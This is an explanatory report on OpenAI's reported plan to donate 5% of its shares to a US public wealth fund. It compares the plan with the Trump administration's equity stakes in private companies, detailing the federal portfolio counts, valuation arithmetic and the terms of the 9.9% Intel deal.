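# OpenAI's offer of shares to the US government, compared with the Trump administration's stakes in private companies

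## What it means for the US government to own part of a company

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had discussed donating 5% of its shares to a US public wealth fund. OpenAI uses that name for a fund that would hold assets linked to AI and pass the returns to citizens. It wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same. By then the Trump administration had taken, or agreed to take, equity stakes (part-ownership in the form of shares) in dozens of companies. The largest is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the government received in exchange for federal grants.

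### What a shareholder gets

In the simplest case, a government that owns 10% of a company's shares has a claim to 10% of its profits and assets, though most real deals are more complicated, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2026, when President Trump was showing an interest in federal stakes in the AI giants, Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* that just 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. The government receives cash from its stake only when it sells shares or the company pays a dividend, which is a distribution of profit to shareholders.

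Shares usually carry votes too, which owners use to elect the board of directors and to approve or reject mergers. An investor can agree to give up control of those votes as part of a deal. *How the Government Invests* (Council on Foreign Relations, April 2026) describes federal deals with widely varying terms. In some, the government kept the right to vote independently, and in others it agreed to vote with management. A passive stake comes without a board seat or a say in running the company, and the government's stake in Intel is the main example. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found from Intel's securities filings that the government has no seat on the company's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

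Some investors also negotiate information rights, which let them see accounts or plans that outsiders cannot. The government has no such rights at Intel, but Intel has to publish its accounts because its shares trade on a stock exchange. Private companies don't have to publish theirs. Roytburg found no public securities filings for the federal stakes in Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets, or xLight, which makes lasers for chip production, so taxpayers have little means of checking what the government learns as an owner of those companies.

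### How a stake differs from a grant, a loan, a tax and a rule

Suppose the government puts $100 million into a company that is worth $1 billion once it has the money. If the money is a grant, the government does not get it back, although it may attach conditions and milestones. If it is a loan, the company owes $100 million plus interest, however well it performs. If the government buys a 10% stake instead, its shares will be worth $300 million if the company's value triples, and probably nothing if the company fails, because lenders are paid first. An owner therefore has a much stronger interest in the company's commercial success than a lender, who mostly wants it to stay solvent.

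The corporate income tax already gives the government part of the profits of profitable AI companies. But Congress sets taxes for whole classes of companies, whereas officials negotiate a stake with one company at a time. A company also owes income tax only once it has taxable profits, while a stake gains value as soon as investors start to expect profits, even if the company is still losing money.

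Enforcing rules on companies does not ordinarily make the government richer or poorer as an investor. But the government already earns income from some sales that it has the power to forbid, through a deal that involves no shares. CSIS describes an arrangement in which the chip designers Nvidia and AMD give the government a portion of their revenue from chip sales to China, and in exchange the government allows them to sell certain chips there.

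Many federal deals combine several of these tools. The Council on Foreign Relations found in April 2026 that half of the deals included debt, either new loans or changes to old ones.

### Kinds of shares, and rights to shares

Common stock is the ordinary kind of share, which usually carries votes. If the company fails, common shareholders are paid last. Preferred shareholders receive their dividends, and their part of whatever is left after a failure, before common shareholders get anything. They can often convert their shares into common stock. For example, the Pentagon's preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials pays a 7% dividend and converts at $30.03 a share, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore collect dividends while the share price is low and convert if it climbs well above $30.

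A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $20 and the shares trade at $50, the holder can buy at $20 and gain $30 a share. If they trade at $15, the holder leaves the warrant unused. Some federal warrants set the price so low that the shares are almost free. The Defense Department has ten years to buy another 3.75% of the mining company Trilogy Metals at one cent a share, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. The department can use another part of the warrant only if construction goes ahead on a road to the company's mines in Alaska.

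A golden share is a single special share that gives its holder a veto over specified decisions but little or no claim on profits. The government has one in U.S. Steel, where it has no ordinary financial interest. At Intel, by contrast, it has a large financial interest but very little say in the company's decisions.

Dilution is the fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares. An investor with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%. If the company then issues 10 more shares to the government, the investor owns 10 of 110, or about 9.1%. Whether that leaves the investor poorer depends on what the company got for the new shares. Dilution is one reason the Intel deal was contentious. The money for the deal came largely from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds semiconductor factories and research. Primack (2026) points out in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big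 shareholder* that the original plan for the CHIPS Act grants involved no dilution.

### How large the federal portfolio is

The most complete public record of the stakes is a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In the fall of 2026, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, by Hillman, counted 48 deals worth $30.3 billion since January 2025. Four agencies hold the stakes: the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government's development bank.

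| Date of count | Deals | Announced investment | Commerce | Defense | DFC | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2026 | 30 | $26.7 billion | 17 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| July 30, 2026 | 37 | $27.6 billion | 24 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Fall 2026 | 48 | $30.3 billion | 29 | 13 | 6 | 2 |

In every row, the agency figures add up to two more than the number of deals, probably because agencies share a couple of them. Commerce made all seven deals that Hillman added in late July, and Defense made six of the eleven added since. The eighteen deals added after mid-July are small, totaling about $3.6 billion, or an average of $200 million each, compared with $8.9 billion for Intel alone.

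The $30.3 billion is the amount the government has announced it will invest, and the shares may be worth much more or less. The government's holding in Intel was at one point worth $61 billion after the share price rose, but a sell-off cut it to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to 后 (2026), *43项涉股交易、约300亿美元支出，特朗普政府投资回报率如何？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That $20 billion fall equals about two thirds of everything the government had announced it would invest. The government does not always supply the money itself. Under a plan from October 2026, Japan will provide up to $21 billion to finance new plants for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and the Commerce Department receives about 4% of the company, Ehsan writes.

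Chips and raw materials make up most of the list. By one count, it includes 14 semiconductor deals, at least 16 deals with producers of metals, minerals and other natural resources, and stakes in nine quantum-computing companies.

### Why other counts differ

Other counts give 40 companies or more, and the differences come mostly from what each organization includes. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals, so a company with three federal awards appears once. It includes pending deals, unused warrants and the U.S. Steel golden share, but excludes the DFC's investments because Congress expressly authorized that agency in 2018 to buy minority stakes. On this basis, a Cato analyst put the total at 40 after four new deals on October 22, 2026. CBS News reported 41 on December 1 in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

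The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 deals in late October. Ehsan attributes the gap between that figure and Cato's 40 to the DFC, but removing the DFC's six deals would leave 37. Cato must therefore also be counting some companies that the council's tracker omits or groups into one deal.

Neither figure is a count of shares the government holds. The October 22 deals, for example, are letters of intent, which set out preliminary terms before a final contract. Commerce announced a preliminary agreement with xLight in December 2025 but did not complete it until June 2026. Both counts also start in January 2025, so they leave out the DFC's investments from earlier years. According to Henagan (2026), in *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, the DFC's equity program has invested in nearly seventy funds, companies and projects abroad since 2018.

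An official list would settle most of this, but in July 2026 Roytburg found no consolidated list of the government's holdings. A Treasury spokesperson told her that agencies report their equity "in different ways" depending on the legal authority behind each stake (only the DFC's authority is clear-cut). There was still no official list at the end of October, according to Ehsan. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as money spent, much like a grant, and make little provision for recording returns. As a result, Roytburg notes, the rise in Intel's shares appears in no budget document. Anyone who wants to know what the government owns has to rely on think tanks, which piece the portfolio together from announcements and filings.

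### From a planned fund to separate deals

The administration began with a more orderly idea, a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns. On February 3, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to propose how to finance the fund, invest its money and govern it. Many countries have such a fund, and the Emirati fund ADQ has invested in some of the American minerals deals.

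The government acquired its stakes through individual deals instead. It obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, the Pentagon announced its $400 million purchase of MP Materials stock in July, and the Intel agreement followed in August. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC that the Intel deal was "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". A sovereign wealth fund normally has one management and a common investment policy for its assets, but the American stakes were still spread over four agencies more than a year later. Hillman told reporters that the stakes have no equivalent of a financial firm's chief investment officer.

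The federal government acquired most of its earlier shareholdings by rescuing failing companies during economic crises. The current ones did not begin that way, and people disagree about their purpose. CSIS describes them as investments to secure supply chains and reduce dependence on China. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls them bids for control without an exit strategy. "Control" fairly describes the veto at U.S. Steel, but it fits less well with Intel or the four October deals, in which Commerce is to receive nonvoting shares. Her point about the exit is harder to answer, because a rescue has a natural end when the company recovers and a strategic holding does not. The government may also take more stakes. In early December 2026, Primack reported that Trump had publicly mused about one in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

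### Owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest, because its own financial gain could sway decisions it should make on other grounds. Suppose federal officials examine a powerful AI model before its wide release and find a reason to hold it back. Delay may be the right decision for public safety, but it could also reduce the developer's sales and lower the value of the government's shares. A strict decision about a competitor in which the government owns nothing could raise their value. CSIS sees the same problem in export controls, where the government sets terms for a whole industry while holding shares in one of its companies. The conflict exists even if every official ignores the money, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did. Giving up votes and board seats does not remove it, since a shareholder who never votes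 still gains when the share price rises.

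## OpenAI's offer to donate 5% of its shares

Most of the reported details of OpenAI's offer come from unnamed sources. The public record consists mainly of a policy paper OpenAI released in April 2026, Trump's remarks to reporters on June 5, and short statements about a meeting that week between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Senator Bernie Sanders. None of these includes the 5% figure. Two people familiar with the talks gave it to the Financial Times, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed specific terms when the newspaper published its report on July 2, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

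### From a private pitch to a policy paper

Quartz reported that Altman raised the idea with Trump in person in early 2025 and later returned to it in talks with senior officials. Bloomberg also dated the first approach to more than a year before the July report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The Next Web dates the first approach to early 2026, but the same article describes the deal as having been under discussion for more than a year, so 2025 is probably right. None of these accounts gives the percentage Altman had in mind at the time.

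OpenAI published a version of the idea on April 6, 2026, in a paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Besides the fund, the paper's proposals included fast-response safety-net programs and quicker construction of the electric grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and presents them as a starting point for discussion. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June 9.

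Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes at length the Public Wealth Fund passage from OpenAI's paper, which covers the fund's purpose in more detail than its mechanics. Every citizen, including people who own no stocks, would get a stake in the growth from AI. The fund could hold "diversified, long-term assets", both in AI companies and in the much wider group of firms that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the money or shares would come from. Gardels points out that the paper leaves this question open, although The Next Web describes it as a proposal to pool donated shares.

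Altman had suggested a much more ambitious answer elsewhere than the later offer. Gardels quotes his idea for an annual tax, paid in shares, that would take 2.5% of the market value of every company worth more than a set amount. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would hand over about $21 billion in shares in the first year. After two years, the fund would hold roughly as much of the company as a single 5% donation would give it, and after ten years it would hold about 22%.

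### The first week of June

The idea became a public controversy in the first week of June 2026. Sanders announced a plan for the public to take 50% of the large AI companies, and Altman, who was in Washington, asked to see him. They met for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office on Wednesday, June 3. According to unnamed people with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told the senator that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*). On the record, Sanders's spokesperson said Altman had not committed to the senator's main points, and Altman called the meeting "great" but acknowledged that the two "obviously don't agree on everything".

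The news outlet NOTUS reported late the next day that officials were discussing federal stakes in AI companies, and Trump confirmed it aboard Air Force One on Friday, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" but did not commit to any. "We'll look into that," he said, according to Axios's *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*. He also gave a political reason for the idea, saying Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. Axios reported that people in the industry had been talking about stakes of 1% to 5%.

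Trump added that executives of the leading AI companies would come to the White House to discuss the idea, "probably next week". It is unclear whether they did. Neither The Next Web nor Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* mentions such a meeting in its account of the talks a month later.

### What the Financial Times reported

Tom's Hardware summarizes a July 2 *FT* (2026) report on the proposed 5% stake. The shares would go into a vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaska's residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Altman had reportedly proposed the idea to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The *FT* described the discussions as conceptual and early-stage, and said a deal might need an act of Congress. OpenAI declined to comment.

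In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Axios cited its own source, a person familiar with the matter, who said the conversations were very preliminary. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that the talks took place, but not that 5% was a firm offer. Headlines saying OpenAI "offered" or "proposed" a stake suggest something more definite than a discussion at the conceptual stage.

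Most of the terms that would matter in a contract were missing:

| Term | What the press reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the shares | OpenAI would donate them | Whether it would issue new shares or existing owners would give up some of theirs |
| Class | Nothing | Common stock, preferred stock or warrants |
| Votes | Nothing | Whether the shares would carry votes, and who would cast them |
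| Holder | A public wealth fund, or possibly children's savings accounts | Who would run the fund and sit on its board |
| Right to sell | Nothing | Whether the fund could sell, when, and to whom |
| Payout | Possibly a dividend to households | The amount, who would qualify, and where the cash would come from |
| Other companies | Altman wanted each to give the same share | Whether any would |

The savings accounts in the table are the Trump accounts, federal investment accounts that parents can open for their children. Altman had mentioned them as a possible model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quartz cites. If the shares went into those accounts, millions of families would own them; if they went into a federal fund, the government would.

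A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth a large sum but may give the government little formal power. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the business and has legal control over it, so a 5% holder could not outvote it, The Next Web notes. A 5% holder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would also have little power, because the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The OpenAI foundation's control could also complicate the deal, because OpenAI might have to renegotiate the provisions that grant this control to fit in a new and politically sensitive shareholder, according to The Next Web.

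### What 5% would be worth to each American

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, which makes a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion. Divided among about 342 million US residents, that is roughly $125 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would receive about $6. (Sanders's office assumed nearly the same rate when it projected $1,000 a year for every American from a $7 trillion fund.)

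Altman wanted the other companies to join, so it is fair to add Anthropic, the largest of the specialized AI developers. Its last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion. Both companies' valuations are now outdated. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). OpenAI was seeking investment at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

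| 5% of | Value of the stake | Per US resident | Yearly payout of 5%, per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion | $90.9 billion | $266 | $13 |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $137.5 billion | $402 | $20 |

The figures in the bottom two rows are less reliable than they look. OpenAI's is a target, the valuation it hoped investors would accept. In September it had been seeking at least $1.4 trillion, and lowering the target reduced the value of a 5% stake by $7.5 billion. Anthropic's figure is based on the price at which it sold its shares, and their market price has changed every trading day since.

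Still, no plausible correction to the valuations would turn these sums into a significant income. For 5% donations to pay every American $1,000 a year at the same rate, the participating companies would need a combined value of about $137 trillion. Limiting the gift to children would help only somewhat. At the March valuation, OpenAI's 5% would fund a one-time deposit of roughly $580 into an account for each of the about 73 million Americans under 18.

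Prospect compares the likely proceeds of such a fund with what American workers earn, which was almost $12 trillion in 2024. A 5% payout from both stakes at the latest valuations would come to about $6.9 billion a year, which would replace less than a thousandth of those earnings. Shares in AI companies do have the advantage that they would probably gain value if AI put many people out of work. But even if both companies became ten times as valuable, the yearly payout would be only about $200 a person.

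### Where the cash would come from

The calculation above assumes that the fund has cash to pay out, but donated shares provide none until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells some of them. OpenAI was losing money in 2026, and companies that are losing money usually need all the cash they can raise. Anthropic, by contrast, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. But even if Anthropic had distributed all of that to its shareholders, a 5% owner would have received $195 million, or about 57 cents per US resident.

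So the fund would have to sell shares to pay a meaningful dividend in the early years. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would own about 60% of its original shares after ten years. The holding would grow in value only if the share price rose by more than about 5.3% a year.

Shares that are not listed on a stock exchange are harder to sell. The seller has to find private buyers and agree on a price with them, and private companies often restrict such sales. At the March valuation, the fund would need to sell about $2.1 billion of OpenAI stock a year. That is much less than the $20 billion OpenAI was trying to raise in the fall of 2026, but a government sale would compete for the same investors, and OpenAI was already struggling to raise the money. It had raised about $11 billion by December 2, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones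 IPO* (2026).

An article in Fortune (2026) on the Sanders plan raises two questions that apply equally to a donated stake: how the government would earn any income from AI shares, and what would happen if their prices fell. A fund that promised a regular dividend would have to sell more shares when prices were low or cut the dividend, perhaps in a year when many households needed it.

### Who would pay for the donation

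OpenAI would give the shares away, so the government would not have to pay for them. The company's existing owners would bear the cost, and how they split it would depend on where the shares came from.

The simplest way for a company to donate its own shares is to issue new ones. If OpenAI had 1,000 shares, it would have to issue about 53 more to give the government 5% of the new total of 1,053. Every existing owner would then hold 95% of their former percentage, so the foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the company were still worth $852 billion, the value of that stake would drop from $221.5 billion to $210.4 billion, a loss of about $11 billion. The investors, employees and other owners would lose about $31.5 billion between them.

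Selling new shares would dilute OpenAI's owners as much as donating the shares, but the owners would be no poorer because the company would receive cash. If an investor paid $44.8 billion for the same 5%, the company would be worth $896.8 billion including the cash, and the foundation's 24.7% stake would still be worth $221.5 billion.

OpenAI's owners could also donate shares they already hold, so that only the donors' stakes would shrink. If the foundation supplied the entire 5%, its stake would drop to 21%. The public would gain less than a full 5%, though, because the shares would come from a nonprofit.

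Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, argues that donating a small stake before OpenAI lists its shares "costs relatively little". This is true only at the valuation on the day of the donation. The same shares would have been worth $42.6 billion in March and $62.5 billion at December's target valuation, and owners who donated them early would give up all of the later gain. An early donation does change who pays. Before a listing, the cost falls on the private owners, and later buyers can take the government's stake into account in the price they offer. After a listing, it would fall partly on members of the public who had already bought shares, as it would at Anthropic, which has had public shareholders since November.

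The owners might recover the value of the donation if government ownership made the company more valuable, for example by bringing in contracts or reassuring investors. They would break even if the company's value rose by about 5.3%, or about $45 billion at the March valuation.

### The Alaska model

Alaska funds a public dividend with cash from oil royalties. The state saves part of the royalties in the Permanent Fund, which invests in a wide range of assets, and residents receive a payment each year. The royalties continue for as long as companies pump oil, and the fund does not depend on how well any one of those companies does.

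Altman's version would start with a single gift of shares, and no one has reported any plan for later contributions. At least at first, all of the fund's wealth would be in one industry, unlike the fund in OpenAI's own April paper, which was meant to hold diversified assets. To diversify, Altman's fund would have to sell most of its AI shares and buy other assets. That would be sensible for a saver, but it would weaken the link between the public's dividend and the success of AI.

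Nolan calls Alaska the closest domestic model but doubts that it transfers easily to a national fund that owns shares in loss-making companies that have not yet gone public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told her that both OpenAI's plan and Sanders's left open who would sit on the fund's board and how the dividend would reach households. Alaska's example does not resolve either question, because its fund was designed for one state with income the state already controlled.

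### Why OpenAI might make the offer

OpenAI's stated reason is that the public should share in the gains from AI. According to the Financial Times's sources, Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to do this. The April paper makes the case more fully, arguing that AI could leave wealth and control with a few people unless governments act to spread them. Gardels takes the proposal seriously on these grounds, but warns readers to expect anything from a big technology company to serve the company's own interests first.

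Many others think the company mainly wants goodwill. The Financial Times wrote that a stake could help OpenAI secure good relations with the administration and address the political backlash against AI. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a PR stunt, and one who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". *Prospect* suggests that the offer may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". The timing gives these critics some support, since the offer was reported six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

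Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in a podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, that Altman wanted to signal to investors that the government was on his side and would steer contracts to OpenAI, which would make a stock-market listing more attractive. He believed that the company was in financial trouble and had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. This surprised his colleague Rebecca Patterson, who had just said on the podcast that OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

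OpenAI's later difficulty in raising $20 billion fits Mallaby's view of its finances better than hers, but it is weaker evidence about the motive for the offer. Altman first pitched the idea in early 2025, long before that funding round, and his proposal for a tax payable in shares would have cost OpenAI far more than 5% over time. This suggests he had a real interest in public ownership. It does not explain why he pressed the case when he did, and he could have believed in the policy while also seeing that it would please the president.

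Critics also object to the offer itself, whatever its motive. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the fund would either rest on hype or be far too small to cover the damage AI does. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, predicted that 5% would look modest beside Sanders's 50%, The Next Web reports. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud-computing network io.net, worried instead that even a small stake would give one AI company a government "stamp of approval" and hurt competition. His objection is strong if OpenAI is the only donor but much weaker if every leading developer gives the same share, as Altman proposed, although smaller companies outside the arrangement could still suffer.

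### Whether other companies would join

None of the other companies had agreed to take part when the July reports appeared. Anthropic had already distanced itself in June. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that a person close to the company said Trump's announcement caught Anthropic off guard and that it was not talking to the administration about giving up equity. Anthropic is not opposed to the general idea, however. Axios notes that it had supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" in a recent paper, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, though supporting such accounts does not commit the company to funding them with its own shares.

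The Next Web names Google and Meta as other possible participants and reports that neither they nor Anthropic had commented publicly. Neither The Next Web nor Tom's Hardware mentions xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

An equal percentage would cover different kinds of business at these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly AI businesses. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to much larger companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI has merged with SpaceX, which builds rockets. Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to donate shares in the whole business or separate the AI part and value it. No one has reported which option Altman had in mind. If the rivals didn't donate, OpenAI's owners would bear a cost that their competitors avoided, but OpenAI wouldn't have to share any goodwill the donation earned.

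### The position in December 2026

Neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced an agreement by early December 2026, and reporting on the talks appears to have stopped after July. The July reports mention Sanders's bill for compulsory public ownership in AI companies, which Altman does not support, but no bill that would set up a voluntary fund.

The companies' stock-market filings might eventually show whether a federal stake is still under consideration, since a company that sells shares to the public must disclose significant risks to their value. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially submitted its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so investors could not read it. Anthropic also began with a confidential filing, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, drew ten main lessons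 from it, none of which concerns a government stake. This is only weak evidence that the filing doesn't mention one, because he could easily have left a sentence or two about a hypothetical donation out of his top ten.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale and was due to begin trading on November 19, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing. In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), and by December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. The delay gives OpenAI more time to make a donation before its shares trade publicly, but leaves the public without a market price by which to judge what 5% of the company is worth.

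## Intel: promised grants exchanged for a 9.9% stake

Intel disclosed its contract with the government in its securities filings, while OpenAI and the administration have published no terms. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release $8.9 billion that the government had awarded Intel but not yet paid. In return, Intel agreed to issue the department 433.3 million new shares.

### The unpaid awards

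Intel was once the world's largest chipmaker, but it missed much of the AI boom and reported a loss of $16.6 billion for one quarter of 2024. It was also spending heavily on a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design. To increase chip production in the United States, the Biden administration gave Intel two awards. One was about $3 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies. The other was a contract for up to $7.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants, which the Commerce Department would pay in stages as Intel built or modernized plants in four states.

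By late June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the CHIPS Act grant and had requested another $850 million that it had already earned, according to Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). Paisner is an Intel shareholder suing to cancel the deal, so his account is one-sided, but these figures come from Intel's own quarterly report.

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, called the grant contract "ironclad" in December 2024. Three months later Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick signaled that he might withhold grants. Intel began warning investors that it did not know when the government would pay.

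### From a call to resign to a share deal

In early August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive in March. Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly controlled dozens of Chinese companies and had invested in at least eight firms with reported ties to China's military (Fortune, 2025). On August 7 Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately" (Axios, *Trump demands Intel CEO resign, alleging conflicts over China ties*, 2025). Intel's shares fell 5% that day while the market rose, according to another Fortune (2025) article. Tan told employees that misinformation was circulating about his past roles and that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards.

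Intel could not easily ignore the president because, according to CTech, his administration could withhold the subsidy, limit export licenses for sales to countries such as China, and refuse exemptions from a 100% tariff on imported chips.

Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent at the White House on August 11. Trump's tone changed at once, and he praised Tan's "amazing story" and said members of his Cabinet would continue the talks (Woodhouse, 2025, *Trump says Intel CEO has 'amazing story,' sets Cabinet talks*). Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan had replied he would consider it. On another occasion, he said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

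Lutnick said Tan had already told him that he did not want the CHIPS Act money as a handout, CTech reports, though neither man explained why. If Lutnick is right, Tan may have been open to some kind of exchange before Trump attacked him.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's report on internal Intel documents from the shareholder lawsuit, which cover the following days. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. According to the board's minutes, the directors did not find the proposed terms attractive "in their current form". They approved the deal two days later, on August 22.

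Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The money arrived quickly, on August 27. But the board could have won faster payment and still had little choice about handing over the shares. Trump says he asked for 10% at the first meeting, and the government got 9.9%.

### What the contract provides

Intel described the main terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a notice that listed companies must file about major events.

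| Term | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Rest of the CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion for 274.6 million shares, or $20.74 each |
| Secure Enclave money | $3.175 billion for 158.7 million shares, or $20.00 each |
| Total | $8.870 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each on average |
| Warrant | A right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20, usable only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business |
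| Board seat | None |
| Votes | The government votes with Intel's board, with some exceptions |
| Sale of the shares | Barred for one year, then allowed only in offerings to many investors |

The usual figure of 9.9% is the government's new shares as a percentage of the 4,377 million shares Intel had before it issued them. The government's stake was 9.0% of the total after the new shares were included. Intel has issued more shares since, and Intel (2026) reported 5,026 million in April 2026, which put the stake at about 8.6%.

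Intel issued the 274.6 million shares directly to the government when the grant money arrived. It placed the other 158.7 million in escrow with a third party, which releases one share for every $20 the government makes in Secure Enclave payments. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares for free, and Intel cancels the other half.

This rule gives the government a financial reason not to pay when Intel's share price is low. Suppose it has made none of the Secure Enclave payments. It can pay $3.175 billion and receive all 158.7 million shares, or pay nothing and receive 79.4 million. Paying is more profitable only if the shares are worth more than $40 each. They traded at about $25 when the two sides signed and about $60 in early December 2026, though they had been as low as $34.95 within the previous year. The government also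 wants the secure chips, so it may well pay whatever the share price.

### The price and who bore the discount

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on August 22, 2025. The government's average price of $20.47 was $4.33 lower, a discount of 17.5%. Over all 433.3 million shares, the discount was worth about $1.9 billion. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts the discount at about 20%.

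On August 18, shortly before the government's deal, Intel (2025) announced that the Japanese investment group SoftBank would buy $2 billion of new Intel stock at $23 a share, a higher price than the government paid. At SoftBank's price, the government's $8.87 billion would have bought about 48 million fewer shares.

Intel's existing shareholders bore the cost in proportion to their holdings. How much they lost depends on whether investors had expected Intel to receive the grants anyway. Intel's 4.377 billion existing shares were worth $108.5 billion at the closing price.

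- If investors expected no more grant money, the deal added $8.9 billion in cash. The company would then be worth $117.4 billion, or $24.41 for each of its 4,810 million shares. The existing owners would lose 39 cents a share, or $1.7 billion in total.
- If investors already counted on all of the grant money, the deal added nothing to the company's value. Each share would be worth $22.57, and the existing owners would lose $2.23 a share, or $9.8 billion in total.

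The real loss was probably in between, because Intel had a signed contract but Lutnick had hinted that he might not honor it. These figures also leave out the value to Intel of the obligations the government dropped.

### What Intel gained from money it was already promised

Intel announced the deal as an $8.9 billion government investment in its stock. Three days later, Trump wrote on social media that he had paid "ZERO" for the same shares, worth about $11 billion. The government did pay Intel, but with money from awards made before Trump took office, as Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) also reports.

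Some of the promised money was more certain than the rest. Intel had already earned at least $850 million, so the deal only sped up that payment. Another $4.8 billion depended on construction milestones. Intel gained more here, because the Commerce Department removed the milestones and paid everything at once. Tan had announced in July that Intel would slow construction in Ohio, so under the old contract it might have received some of the money late or not at all. The $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave is the worst part of the deal for Intel, because the program's original conditions still apply to each payment and Intel now also gives up shares when the money arrives.

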